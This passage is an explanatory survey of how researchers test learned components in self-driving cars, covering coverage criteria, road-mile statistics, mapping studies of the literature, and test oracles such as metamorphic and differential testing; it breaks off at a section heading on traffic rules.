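# Testing machine-learning software in self-driving cars: a map of the research

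## Self-driving software and why it is hard to test

A self-driving car has sensors, typically cameras along with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and computers that turn the sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels of driving automation in its document J3016, from none at level 0 to full automation at level 5. Up to level 2, a human has to supervise throughout, and the software counts as driver assistance. From level 3 up, the system does the driving, but at levels 3 and 4 it does so only within its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one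 city, in any weather except snow.

Researchers use these terms loosely. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "ADS" for driver assistance as well, because the paper is about how people set up tests rather than who is responsible at the wheel.

Many self-driving systems are a chain of software modules. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. Perception software takes camera and lidar data and outputs an object labelled "pedestrian" and its position. Localization software estimates where the car is and how it is moving. Planning software computes a manoeuvre, in this case slowing to a stop, and control software converts it into brake and steering commands. Perception relies heavily on learned components, usually neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of writing rules for their behaviour.

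An end-to-end system replaces part or all of the chain with learned mappings from sensor data to driving decisions. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses an early case, a network that Bojarski and colleagues trained to produce steering commands directly from raw sensor data. The network had no separate lane detector or path planner to inspect.

### How engineers test ordinary safety-critical code

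Conventional testing starts from requirements, which are written statements of what the software must do. Engineers derive test cases from each requirement, pairing inputs with an expected result. The test oracle is the rule for deciding whether the observed behaviour is correct, and for ordinary code it usually comes from the requirement.

A program might brake the car whenever an object is in the lane ahead and the time to collision is under two seconds. To test this rule, a tester sets up an object 1.5 seconds from collision, runs the code and checks for a brake command. Deciding when to stop testing is harder, because nobody can try every input. Engineers therefore choose an adequacy criterion, a rule about what the tests must exercise to be sufficient, and measure coverage, the share of those requirements the tests have exercised so far. Most adequacy criteria for code concern its structure.

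The braking rule combines two conditions, "object in lane" and "under two seconds", into one decision using "and". In the table, TF means the first condition is true and the second is false.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | A smallest set for the braking rule | A mistake that this set misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | TT | "or" typed in place of "and" |
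| Decision coverage | Make the whole decision true and false | TT, FT | Code that ignores the time to collision |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT | Code that never brakes |
| Condition/decision coverage | Both of the above | TT, FF | "or" in place of "and" |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition affects the outcome by itself | TT, TF, FT | Code that also brakes when both conditions are false |
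| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination | TT, TF, FT, FF | None in the logic of this decision |

MC/DC is the most demanding of these criteria in common use. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* gives the definition from DO-178B, the guidance document for airborne software. The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, and every condition and every decision must take all its possible outcomes. The tester must also show that each condition independently affects its decision, by varying only that condition. For the braking rule, comparing TT with FT isolates the effect of the object, and comparing TT with TF isolates the effect of the time.

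MC/DC is attractive because it can need far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for every combination. The difference is small for two conditions, but Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report logical expressions with more than 36 conditions in real airborne code. At 100 tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

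DO-178B requires MC/DC only for software whose failure could be catastrophic. In a 1999 industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, 74% of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, lists MC/DC as "highly recommended" at its top risk level, according to Synopsys, a company that sells design and testing software.

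Software can have full coverage and still be incorrect. Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing, and that the tests themselves have to come from the requirements. If the programmers forgot to implement a requirement, tests written from the code will never reveal the omission, because there is no code for it. Structural coverage adds a check in the other direction by identifying code that no requirements-based test has reached. Such code may contain behaviour that nobody asked for, or it may point to a gap in the tests. The method therefore depends on a reasonably complete list of requirements and a program whose structure reflects what it does.

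### What changes when the component is learned

If the first condition of the braking rule becomes "a pedestrian is in the lane ahead", and a neural network computes from a camera image whether it is true, the rule itself is as testable as before. Three tests still achieve MC/DC. The difficulty is now in testing whether the network's output for the first condition is correct.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights, and training tunes these weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) note in *Safely Entering the Deep* that a network of the time could have hundreds of millions of weights. Reading them would not tell an engineer how the network responds to a person in a wheelchair, so the usual kind of source-code review cannot check the network's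 behavior.

Self-driving software is also hard to test because some of its functions have no complete specification. "Identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard it addresses, but nobody can refine it into a complete set of rules for which images contain a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues, building on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggest that this kind of function may be inherently unspecifiable, because people themselves seem to grasp such categories partly through examples. The training set then serves as the specification, and it is necessarily incomplete. It may also contain the fewest examples of dangerous situations, which matter most but are rare in ordinary driving data.

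Some partial rules do exist, such as Salay and colleagues' example that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, which a developer can use to throw out false detections. Such a rule can rule out some wrong answers but cannot confirm a right one. A human label can confirm that the network was right, but only about the labeled image. Developers also know in advance that a trained network will sometimes be wrong, so they replace the old standard of no known incorrect outputs with an error rate, which they estimate from a finite sample.

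Code coverage is also a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A typical image network puts every picture through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single photograph can execute almost every line of the program while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other pictures. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that structural coverage is hard to define for networks because their control flow does not represent what they learned in training. This is a problem with neural networks more than with machine learning in general. A decision tree, another kind of trained model, consists of explicit branches, so branch coverage and MC/DC apply to it directly, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out. For networks, researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, which counts the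 units that a set of tests activates.

Retraining causes another problem, because adding a thousand images of cyclists and training the network again may shift weights everywhere. Correcting a braking rule in ordinary code changes one line, and programmers can trace what depends on it. Salay and colleagues observe that training can give a different result even on the same data, because the optimisation procedure has many possible end points, and that two of these can differ greatly in structure while behaving alike. That makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. They also argue that an end-to-end system lacks the separate unit that engineers would normally test on its own. In 2017 they advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage such designs.

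Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and judged that about 40% do not apply to learned components. These are the techniques that involve reading or measuring code, such as the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which has no counterpart in a network. Others apply unchanged, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, which does not depend on how the component works inside. Fault injection also still applies, since a tester can break connections in a network or scramble its weights and observe the effect.

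### Ways of running a test

Because inspecting learned driving software reveals so little, much of the testing consists of putting it in situations and watching how it behaves. A scenario describes such a situation by specifying the road and its conditions, the other road users, and how they behave over time. A scenario might start as "a child runs out from between parked cars on a wet street while a van approaches from the other side", but a tester also needs positions, speeds and timings to run it.

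The simplest approach is offline testing, in which the tester runs the learned component on fixed inputs, recorded or generated, and compares its outputs with labels or with what a human driver did. The outputs do not affect later inputs. In closed-loop testing, the driving system's actions move a real or simulated vehicle and so change the system's next inputs. If a steering network errs slightly to the left on every frame, an offline test records a series of small errors, each measured from the middle of the lane, where the human driver kept the car during the recording. In closed loop, the same errors may add up until the car crosses the line, or they may cancel out.

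Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the equipment is real, and engineers name them accordingly:

- In model-in-the-loop testing both the driving logic and its surroundings are computational models.
- In software-in-the-loop testing the actual driving software runs against a simulated environment.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing physical hardware, such as the car's electronic control unit, receives simulated inputs.
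- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing a physical car drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual, for example braking on an empty track for a pedestrian who exists only in the computer.

Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that you cannot tell from the labels which parts of a set-up are simulated. Two laboratories can both report a hardware-in-the-loop test even if one fed its control unit recorded camera images and the other fed it computer-generated ones.

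### Why road miles are not enough

An obvious alternative is to put the car on public roads and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to drive for such a test. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let R be the rate of deaths per mile. If the chance of a death is the same on every mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − R)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than R, the tester needs enough miles that a car with rate R would have got through them without a death only with probability 1 − C. Solving for n, and using the fact that ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R when R is tiny, gives

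n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For C = 0.95, the numerator is about 3.0. Dividing it by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles, roughly three times the distance that human drivers cover per death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This calculation assumes no deaths; with one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

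Kalra and Paddock also asked for more than an upper limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 deaths, and at the human rate that takes 8.8 billion miles. Their results for three kinds of event, with the driving time for the same 100 cars, were:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is no worse than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
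| Estimate the rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show a rate 20% better than the human one (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 80% power in the last row means that a fleet that is actually 20% safer would pass the test four times in five. The table as a whole is less discouraging than its first column, because a developer can learn something about injuries and crashes from driving. A larger fleet also takes less time, and a thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. But the fleet must still drive the same total number of miles, and a developer who wants the answer before carrying the public has to accumulate them beforehand.

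The arithmetic is sound, but it treats every mile as equally risky, when an empty motorway at noon is plainly safer than a city junction at night. A system with a narrow ODD needs a human benchmark from the same roads and conditions. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge this when they say that their numbers are for cars able to drive anywhere a human can. The benchmark also changes over time, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

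Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the car does not change over the miles being counted. But developers change their software constantly, and a retrained network may behave differently in ways that nobody can predict by inspecting its weights. Miles driven before a change therefore count only to the extent that the developer can show that they still describe the new version. Read strictly, the calculation would require restarting the count after every change, though nobody would apply it that strictly.

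Another objection is that the calculation leaves out everything a developer knew before the first mile. In a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a later reanalysis argued that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the claims a developer could already make, since nobody would build such a car without abundant precautions. Even then, as the co-author acknowledged, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence that came before it. That earlier confidence has to come from something other than road miles.

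Simulation is the leading candidate for supplementing road testing. Kalra and Paddock listed it among the methods that would be needed, and Lambertenghi and colleagues give the practical reasons: a simulator can repeat rare and dangerous situations, costs less, can run many tests at once and puts no bystander at risk. But simulated miles cannot be used directly in the formula, which assumes the mix of situations found in real traffic. Developers use simulators to skip uneventful miles and repeat rare situations, such as a child running out between parked cars, thousands of times. To turn the resulting failures into a rate per mile, they have to know how often such situations occur on real roads. The result also depends on the reality gap, the difference between a simulated drive or sensor reading and its real-world counterpart.

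## How the research has been counted and classified

So many papers now propose ways of testing learned software that some researchers study the papers themselves. In a systematic mapping study, they collect original papers, called primary studies, using a stated search and selection procedure, then sort them into categories to show which areas have many papers and which have few. The percentage of papers in each category depends on many small decisions about what to search for and what to keep, so it may be less precise than it looks.

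### How a mapping study works

Lambertenghi and colleagues report these decisions in detail for their study of the reality gap. They started with a set of questions for every paper, such as whether it measures the gap between simulation and reality or tries to reduce it, and what the researchers compared their results with. They recorded the answers in a spreadsheet with a row for each paper and a column for each item of information.

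Next, to build a search string, they deliberately picked ten dissimilar papers they already knew and adjusted the string until it found all ten without too many irrelevant results. The final string has three groups of terms, covering testing ("test", "quality"), the relation between simulation and reality ("sim2real", "in the loop"), and driving ("self-driving", "adaptive cruise control"). A paper had to contain at least one term from each group in its title, abstract or keywords. On 4 May 2026 they ran the search on Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, for papers in English from 2018 onwards. It returned 4,195 records.

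An automatic rule based on publisher and venue then removed 1,009 records whose peer review the reviewers could not verify, leaving 3,186 for people to screen. They kept a paper if it was mainly about automated driving and measured or reduced a difference between simulation and reality that matters for testing. They rejected 2,899 papers as irrelevant, including those that only aimed to train better driving systems, and set aside 52 surveys. That left 235 primary studies, about one in eighteen of the original records.

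Three reviewers shared the screening. After about a third of the records, they examined their 91 new inclusions together and removed five as irrelevant and one as a duplicate. A second reviewer also checked the 999 papers they had rejected as irrelevant by then. For the remaining 2,074 records, a single reviewer made each decision, and all three discussed only the uncertain cases. This saved a lot of work, but if one reviewer confidently rejected a relevant paper, nobody else was likely to notice.

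Coding is the step in which reviewers read each included paper and fill in its row. Some columns offer a fixed list of answers. For others, such as the technique used, Lambertenghi and colleagues first wrote a short description and only later grouped similar descriptions into categories. Two people can read the same paper differently, so reviewers often have several coders work independently on a sample and measure how far they agree. Lambertenghi's team used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

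κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of coders who chose the same category, averaged over everything they coded. Three coders make three pairs, so an item on which two agree and the third differs scores one third. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring the share of all answers that fell into each category and adding the squares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

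Lambertenghi and colleagues obtained a kappa of 0.79, which they call substantial. If 40% of pairs would agree by chance, that kappa would mean about 87% did agree. But the figure comes only from the ten hand-picked pilot papers, before the coders had settled their disagreements and revised the rules. The coding of the other 225 papers may have been more consistent because of those revisions, or less consistent because the coders no longer all worked through every paper independently. The figure also excludes the free-text columns and doesn't measure whether the reviewers selected the right papers.

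The last step is to count the papers in each category. One paper can belong to several categories, so the numbers in a chart may add up to more than the total number of papers.

### What the counts cannot show

A count of papers measures how much attention researchers have given a topic. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% of the studies they counted try to reduce the reality gap, but the percentage would be the same if every attempt had failed. A paper with a toy example also counts the same as one reporting a year of experiments on a test track. A category may also be large because the work is easy to do, for instance when a suitable dataset is free to download.

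Some reviewers assess quality separately. In *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019) rated the 37 papers they reviewed on five criteria for reporting quality. These ratings help a reader decide how far to trust a paper's account of its experiment, but they do not establish that the technique works, since a team can report an ineffective technique well.

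### What kinds of testing researchers have studied

In *Testing machine learning based systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) give a much broader classification than the one for the reality gap. They used 33 questions to analyse 70 primary studies on functional testing, which checks whether a system does what it should and leaves aside matters such as security. Their study covers machine learning in any field, though they use a self-driving car as their example throughout. They sorted the papers into 11 groups by the main problem each addresses.

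| Problem | Papers | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Test oracle | 13 | Deciding whether the behaviour in a test is right |
| Adequacy criteria | 12 | Deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough |
| Cost of testing | 10 | Getting results from fewer or cheaper runs; eight of these papers concern cars |
| Faults and debugging | 8 | Defining what counts as a fault in a learned component, and finding it |
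| Online monitoring | 8 | Noticing during operation that an input is unlike the training data |
| Realism of inputs | 5 | Making test inputs that could occur in the real world |
| Regression testing | 5 | Choosing which tests to repeat on a new version |
| Scenario specification | 3 | Describing the surroundings in which the system operates |
| Behavioural boundaries | 2 | Finding where a small change in the situation changes the outcome, such as a barely avoidable collision |
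| Data quality | 2 | Checking that the training and test data are representative |
| Integration | 2 | Testing several learned components together |

Riccio and colleagues also recorded the level at which each technique operates. Input testing examines the data, and might reveal that a training set contains hardly any snowy scenes. Model testing runs a learned component by itself, such as a network that predicts steering angles. Integration testing checks how components work together, and system testing covers the complete car, simulated or real. Of the 70 papers, 64% were at the model level, 27% at the system level and 7% at the input level, and one was at the integration level (the other integration paper in the table tested a whole system). Most of the research therefore could not show whether a network's wrong output would make the car do anything dangerous.

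The techniques differ in how much a tester has to know about the component. In 41% of the papers, the tester needs only the component's inputs and outputs, which engineers call black-box testing. Another 43% use white-box techniques, which require access to the trained network's internals, such as its weights or the activity of its units. The remaining 16% use what Riccio's team named "data-box" techniques, which require the training or test data but not the network's internals. An outside tester with no access to a company's network or data could use only the black-box techniques.

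Fifty of the papers used some kind of test oracle:

- In 22 papers the oracle was metamorphic, which means that the tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. A little added noise should not turn a handwritten 5 into another digit.
- Ten papers used failures specific to the application, for example a collision or a missed stop sign.
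- Six papers compared several implementations of the same task and looked for disagreements.
- Six relied on labels that people had given to the inputs.
- Three used mutation, in which the tester deliberately alters a network and checks whether the tests can tell the altered copy from the original.

Adequacy criteria were less common: only 24 of the 70 papers used one, although together those papers used 28 different criteria. About half of the 24 papers used a criterion based on the activity of units inside the network. The most common way to produce test inputs was to alter existing ones, followed by automated search for inputs likely to cause a failure.

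Much of this work used data unrelated to driving. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was by far the most popular dataset in the 70 papers, with 29%. CIFAR-10, a set of colour images in ten classes, had 16%, and the road images released by the online school Udacity had 7%. A technique that is good at finding misread digits might also be good at finding missed pedestrians, but an experiment on digits cannot show whether it is.

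The share of studies on driving depends on how one counts. About 30% of the techniques were designed for autonomous systems, a group that includes cars, driver assistance and other machines such as underwater vehicles. When Riccio and colleagues sorted the papers by type of algorithm, they classified 17 (24%) as autonomous driving. Both figures leave out some work that is clearly about cars, because the team classified techniques by where they could be applied in principle. For example, DeepTest, a method by Tian and colleagues, alters road images to imitate bad weather or a distorted lens. Its full title mentions autonomous cars, but the team counted it among the 56% of techniques that are independent of any domain.

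In 56 of the 70 papers, researchers tested only open-source systems in a laboratory. Eight papers included proprietary systems from industry, and six had no empirical evaluation. Researchers compared their technique with another in only 26 papers. The techniques in 50 papers were not publicly available, which makes it hard for others to compare them.

### How the reviews compare

Since 2020, several teams have reviewed narrower topics. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, collected 89 papers on methods that use a coverage measure to generate, choose or judge tests. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found 15 papers on locating, explaining and repairing faults after a test has failed.

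| Review | Scope | Search | Studies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues (2018) | Verification and validation of safety-critical systems with machine learning | References and citations, starting from 14 papers | 64 | No proposed solution addresses how to specify requirements or how to combine learned and conventional components |
| Sherin and colleagues (2019) | Testing of machine-learning programs | Up to January 2019 | 37 | Too little evidence to compare techniques |
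| Riccio and colleagues (2020) | Functional testing of systems with learned components | February 2019 | 70 | Researchers mostly test models in isolation |
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Coverage-guided testing of deep-learning models | October 2017 to April 2025 | 89 | Methods are fragmented and evaluations lack a common standard |
| Shaw and colleagues (2026) | Debugging of automated driving systems made of modules | January 2015 to February 2025 | 15 | Debugging has received far less attention than testing |
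| Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) | Reality gap in testing automated driving | 2018 to May 2026 | 235 | Most studies try to reduce the gap |

Other reviews divide the field differently. Zhang and Li (2020) covered neural-network control software in safety-critical systems, and Rajabli and colleagues (2020) covered the verification and validation of autonomous cars. Tambon and colleagues (2022) collected 217 papers on the certification of systems with machine learning. According to Shaw and colleagues, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, by Tang and colleagues, treats the testing of single modules separately from the testing of the whole system.

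### Why the totals differ so much

Sherin and colleagues and Riccio and colleagues ran searches on nearly the same subject about a month apart, but Riccio's team ended up with almost twice as many papers. This is partly because Sherin's team dealt mostly with models in isolation, while Riccio's also included whole systems. A 2020 survey by J. M. Zhang and colleagues had 128 papers and included security, privacy and other properties that Riccio's team left out. Two 2018 surveys that covered security or trustworthiness more generally had 178 and 223 papers. None of these numbers is the size of the field, and they cannot be added together because some papers appear in more than one review.

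Which studies a review finds can depend as much on where it searches as on its topic. Riccio and colleagues had 25,082 Scopus records after filtering by document type, subject and language. They then kept only those whose journal or conference had the word "software" in its name, which left 1,035. After adding preprints and removing duplicates, they had 1,175 papers to screen, and 47 passed. They found the other 23 of their 70 studies by following references and citations, a technique called snowballing, and none of these had been in the database results. Without snowballing, they would have missed a third of the final collection, largely because research on testing machine learning also appears at machine-learning and robotics conferences.

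Rules about peer review also affect which papers are counted. When Riccio's team searched, 30 of their 70 papers were available only as preprints, and 18 of those later passed peer review. The rule that Lambertenghi and colleagues used would have excluded all 30 at the time. Guo and colleagues accepted preprints but required at least ten citations, which favours older papers because a paper from early 2025 had little time to collect ten citations by April.

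A review that covers only recent years can make the subject look newer than it is. Borg and colleagues found two bursts of publication. The 29 papers from 2002 to 2007 were mostly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and the 25 from 2013 to 2016 were mostly about cars. A search that begins in 2015 or 2018 misses all of the first burst. Borg and colleagues suggested that carmakers could learn from that earlier aerospace work.

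Vocabulary also causes problems. Shaw and colleagues included "localization" in their search string because programmers speak of localizing a fault, but in this field the word usually means working out where the car is. That probably helps explain why the search returned 6,641 records for a topic with so few relevant papers. The team could not screen them all, so they took the 2,000 that the database ranked as most relevant. They justified the cut-off by noting that all ten of their starting papers appeared in the top 1,300. This is only weak reassurance, because they had drawn the search terms from those same papers. A paper that describes debugging in other words would rank lower or not appear at all.

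Their total of 15 papers also reflects a narrow definition. They excluded general research on explaining what neural networks do, and they left out end-to-end systems because they considered debugging one to be much like analysing any other neural network. A developer looking for help with a faulty driving network would therefore find more than 15 relevant papers.

### Findings that recur

Despite these differences, the reviewers agree on several points, above all that the evaluations are weak. In 2019 Sherin and colleagues found too little empirical evidence to say which techniques work better. A year later Riccio and colleagues complained that researchers had proposed measures of test quality without a theoretical foundation or a proper empirical check. In 2025 Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open question, along with the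 need for standard ways to evaluate methods, even though this line of research has 89 papers.

Reviewers also keep asking for public tools and common benchmarks. Sherin's team and Riccio's both found that metamorphic testing was the most popular technique, which makes sense when nobody can write down the right answer for every input.

Borg and colleagues found a gap in requirements, and none of Riccio's 11 problems is about specifying what a learned component should do. This agreement is only weak support for the finding, because a search for testing techniques would not be expected to collect papers on writing requirements. The other agreements between reviews also call for some caution, because the reviews overlap in the papers they cover. Two reviews that report the same weakness may be describing the same experiments.

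Nobody appears to have counted and classified research across the whole field since Riccio and colleagues did. Guo and colleagues compared their review with six earlier ones. The most recent with a broad scope was a 2023 survey of deep-learning model testing by Hu and colleagues, and the two after it dealt with choosing tests efficiently and testing software libraries. For driving, there are newer surveys of particular areas, such as critical scenarios and high-fidelity simulation. The percentages from Riccio's study cover research up to early 2019, and only one of the 70 papers it reviewed was specifically about recurrent networks, which process sequences. The percentages also predate work on driving systems that use vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together), which Lambertenghi and colleagues now list among the designs that testers have to deal with.

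## How a test decides that the car did something wrong

Riccio and colleagues point out that without a test oracle, a tester can only notice when the program crashes. A recorded drive gives the human driver's steering angle for each image, but no recording covers every image a tester might want to try, such as the same road in fog. Often there is also no single correct angle, because a driver can take a bend a little wide or a little tight, and can pass a stopped van or wait behind it.

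Researchers mostly decide whether the car did something wrong by comparing a system's behaviour on related inputs, comparing two systems on the same input, measuring how close the car came to a crash, or checking the drive against traffic rules.

### Changing the input in a known way

Metamorphic testing needs only a relation between two outputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form for a program p:

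p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

Here f is a change to the input i, and g is the change that should follow in the output. If a program calculates sines, a tester can use sin(−x) = −sin(x) to find mistakes without knowing the sine of any number. For a self-driving car, f might add rain to a photograph of the road, and g would leave the steering angle unchanged.

In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues made the best-known early use of this idea for driving. They tested three networks that predict a steering angle from camera images. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, came second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. The team altered road photographs in nine ways: they changed the brightness or contrast, shifted, enlarged, sheared, rotated or blurred the picture, or added fog or rain with Photoshop filters. They also combined changes, choosing combinations that activated more of the network's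 units.

If the angle had to stay exactly the same, the test would flag many harmless differences, so the team allowed a tolerance:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ.

The car in the Udacity data can steer up to 25° each way, and the team rescaled these angles to a range from −1 to 1. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the limit is 0.30. Suppose the driver steered 0.10 (2.5°) and the network, after the tester adds rain, outputs −0.30 (7.5° the other way). The difference is 0.40 and its square is 0.16, so the network passes. With λ = 2 the limit would be 0.12, and the same output would count as an error.

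At λ = 5, Chauffeur's steering angle can differ from the human driver's by almost 14° before the test counts an error. With the front wheels at that angle, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles turns in a circle about 11.5 metres in radius. The tolerance also grows with the network's ordinary error, so Epoch, the least accurate of the three, is allowed nearly 18°.

The number of errors depends heavily on λ:

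| Change to the image | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change, such as blur | 23,391 | 330 | 3 |
| Rain | 6,133 | 741 | 63 |
| Fog | 9,018 | 4,448 | 2,801 |
| Combined changes | 1,148 | 820 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues reported the 6,339 errors at λ = 5. About two thirds of them (4,112) came from a single network, Rambo, in artificial fog. The team checked the reported errors and judged 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, cases where the network's output was safe. They describe this check as subjective and approximate, and nobody outside the team repeated it for the paper. The check also did not cover errors that the wide tolerance let through.

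Some changes to an image also change the correct steering angle. If a tester rotates a photograph by 30°, someone has to look at the picture to work out what the angle should be. The team therefore counted errors from a simple change only if the network's average error on images with that change stayed close to its average error on the originals. This filter removes many false alarms, but it could also hide a real weakness. If extra brightness ruined the steering on every image, the average error would jump and the filter would exclude the errors caused by brightness.

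Comparing a network only with itself also misses consistent errors, such as steering towards the kerb in both sunshine and rain. *DeepTest* avoids this problem by using the human driver's steering angle, but then every original image needs a label. The relation also covers only steering, because the three networks did not control speed. It therefore can't test whether a car slows down in heavy rain, as a careful driver might while holding the same line.

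The results cover only these networks, which were small by today's standards. Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on some of the altered images, which cut its MSE on other foggy images from 0.18 to 0.10. The fog in both sets was artificial, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog. *DeepRoad* applied the same kind of oracle to weather images from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to make images that the other cannot tell from real ones.

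### Comparing two systems

A tester can also give several systems the same input and look for disagreements, as Pei and colleagues did with neural networks in DeepXplore. This method, called differential testing, needs no labels. It misses mistakes that the systems share, which are likely if they learned from similar data. A disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong, or whether either is, since passing the stopped van and waiting behind it may both be acceptable.

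Differential testing suits developers who retrain often and want to know what changed. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, combine it with metamorphic relations in a method they call CoCoMagic. They run the old and new versions of a driving system through a scenario and then through a changed scenario. For each version they measure E, the extent to which its behaviour breaks the expected relation, with zero or less meaning no violation. An evolutionary search then looks for scenarios with a large value of

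Diff = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

The method was tried in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser, an end-to-end system that uses cameras and lidar. The old version was the published network, and the new version was that network retrained on additional data. In one test, the original scenario has the car crossing a junction in clear weather. The changed scenario adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing, so the car should slow down. The old version stopped at a safe distance. The new version drove on and passed close to the pedestrian, which gave E = 1.14. Because the old version had not broken the relation, Diff was also 1.14.

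Over ten runs of about 500 simulations each, the cases the method found had an average Diff of 1.55, against 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random testing. It also found more distinct cases, except when the team required cases to differ greatly from each other and accepted milder disagreements. Diff measures how strongly the versions disagreed about the relations, which is related to danger but not the same as it. A high Diff can also mean that the new version is better, because the formula doesn't account for the direction of the change.

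CARLA does not reproduce a drive exactly, so a difference between versions could be noise. Whenever a violation exceeded 0.2, the team therefore ran the test twice more and used the median.

The method depends on 11 relations taken from earlier research. Five require the car to slow down, for instance when night falls or a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The other six apply when the car is avoiding an obstacle, and require its steering to stay the same when the tester changes something such as the obstacle's size or the car's starting position. Some of these are doubtful as driving rules, because most drivers would steer further out around a lorry than a bicycle, and a car that starts one lane over may not need to swerve at all.

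A bad relation does less harm when two versions are compared, because Diff is zero if both break it equally. A danger that both versions share also scores zero, so the method can show that an update made the car worse but not that the car is safe. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented CoCoMagic to practitioners at a carmaker, whose initial view was that it could support regression testing.

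### Measuring how close the car came to a crash

In closed-loop tests, an oracle can use the physical outcome. A collision is the most obvious failure, but testers also check whether the car left its lane and how close it came to anything else. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, gives earlier warning. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

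Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10, the time to collision is 4 seconds. But if the car in front starts braking at 4 metres per second squared, they collide after about 2.2 seconds unless the car behind reacts. Time to collision is also undefined when the gap is not shrinking. A car 5 metres behind another on a motorway, both at 30 metres per second, is driving dangerously, but the closing speed is zero. Minimum distance would catch that case, although a 5-metre gap is normal in a traffic jam.

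Any such oracle needs thresholds, and even a sensible threshold can penalise good driving. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines EPDMS, a widely used score for planned paths. EPDMS multiplies together four sub-scores (no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights) and a weighted average of five others, including time to collision, progress and lane keeping. A path that breaks one of the first four rules outright scores zero overall, however smooth it is.

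The lane-keeping rule gives 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for longer than 2 seconds, and 1 otherwise. Song's team applied the score to recorded drives by trained human drivers. Lane keeping averaged 0.87 on the test recordings, so about 13% of the drives broke the rule. In low-scoring scenes, the team found drivers moving over briefly to get round a stopped vehicle, or making less progress because the situation called for caution. A planner that stayed behind the stopped vehicle could score higher than the human who went round it.

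### Traffic rules as formulas

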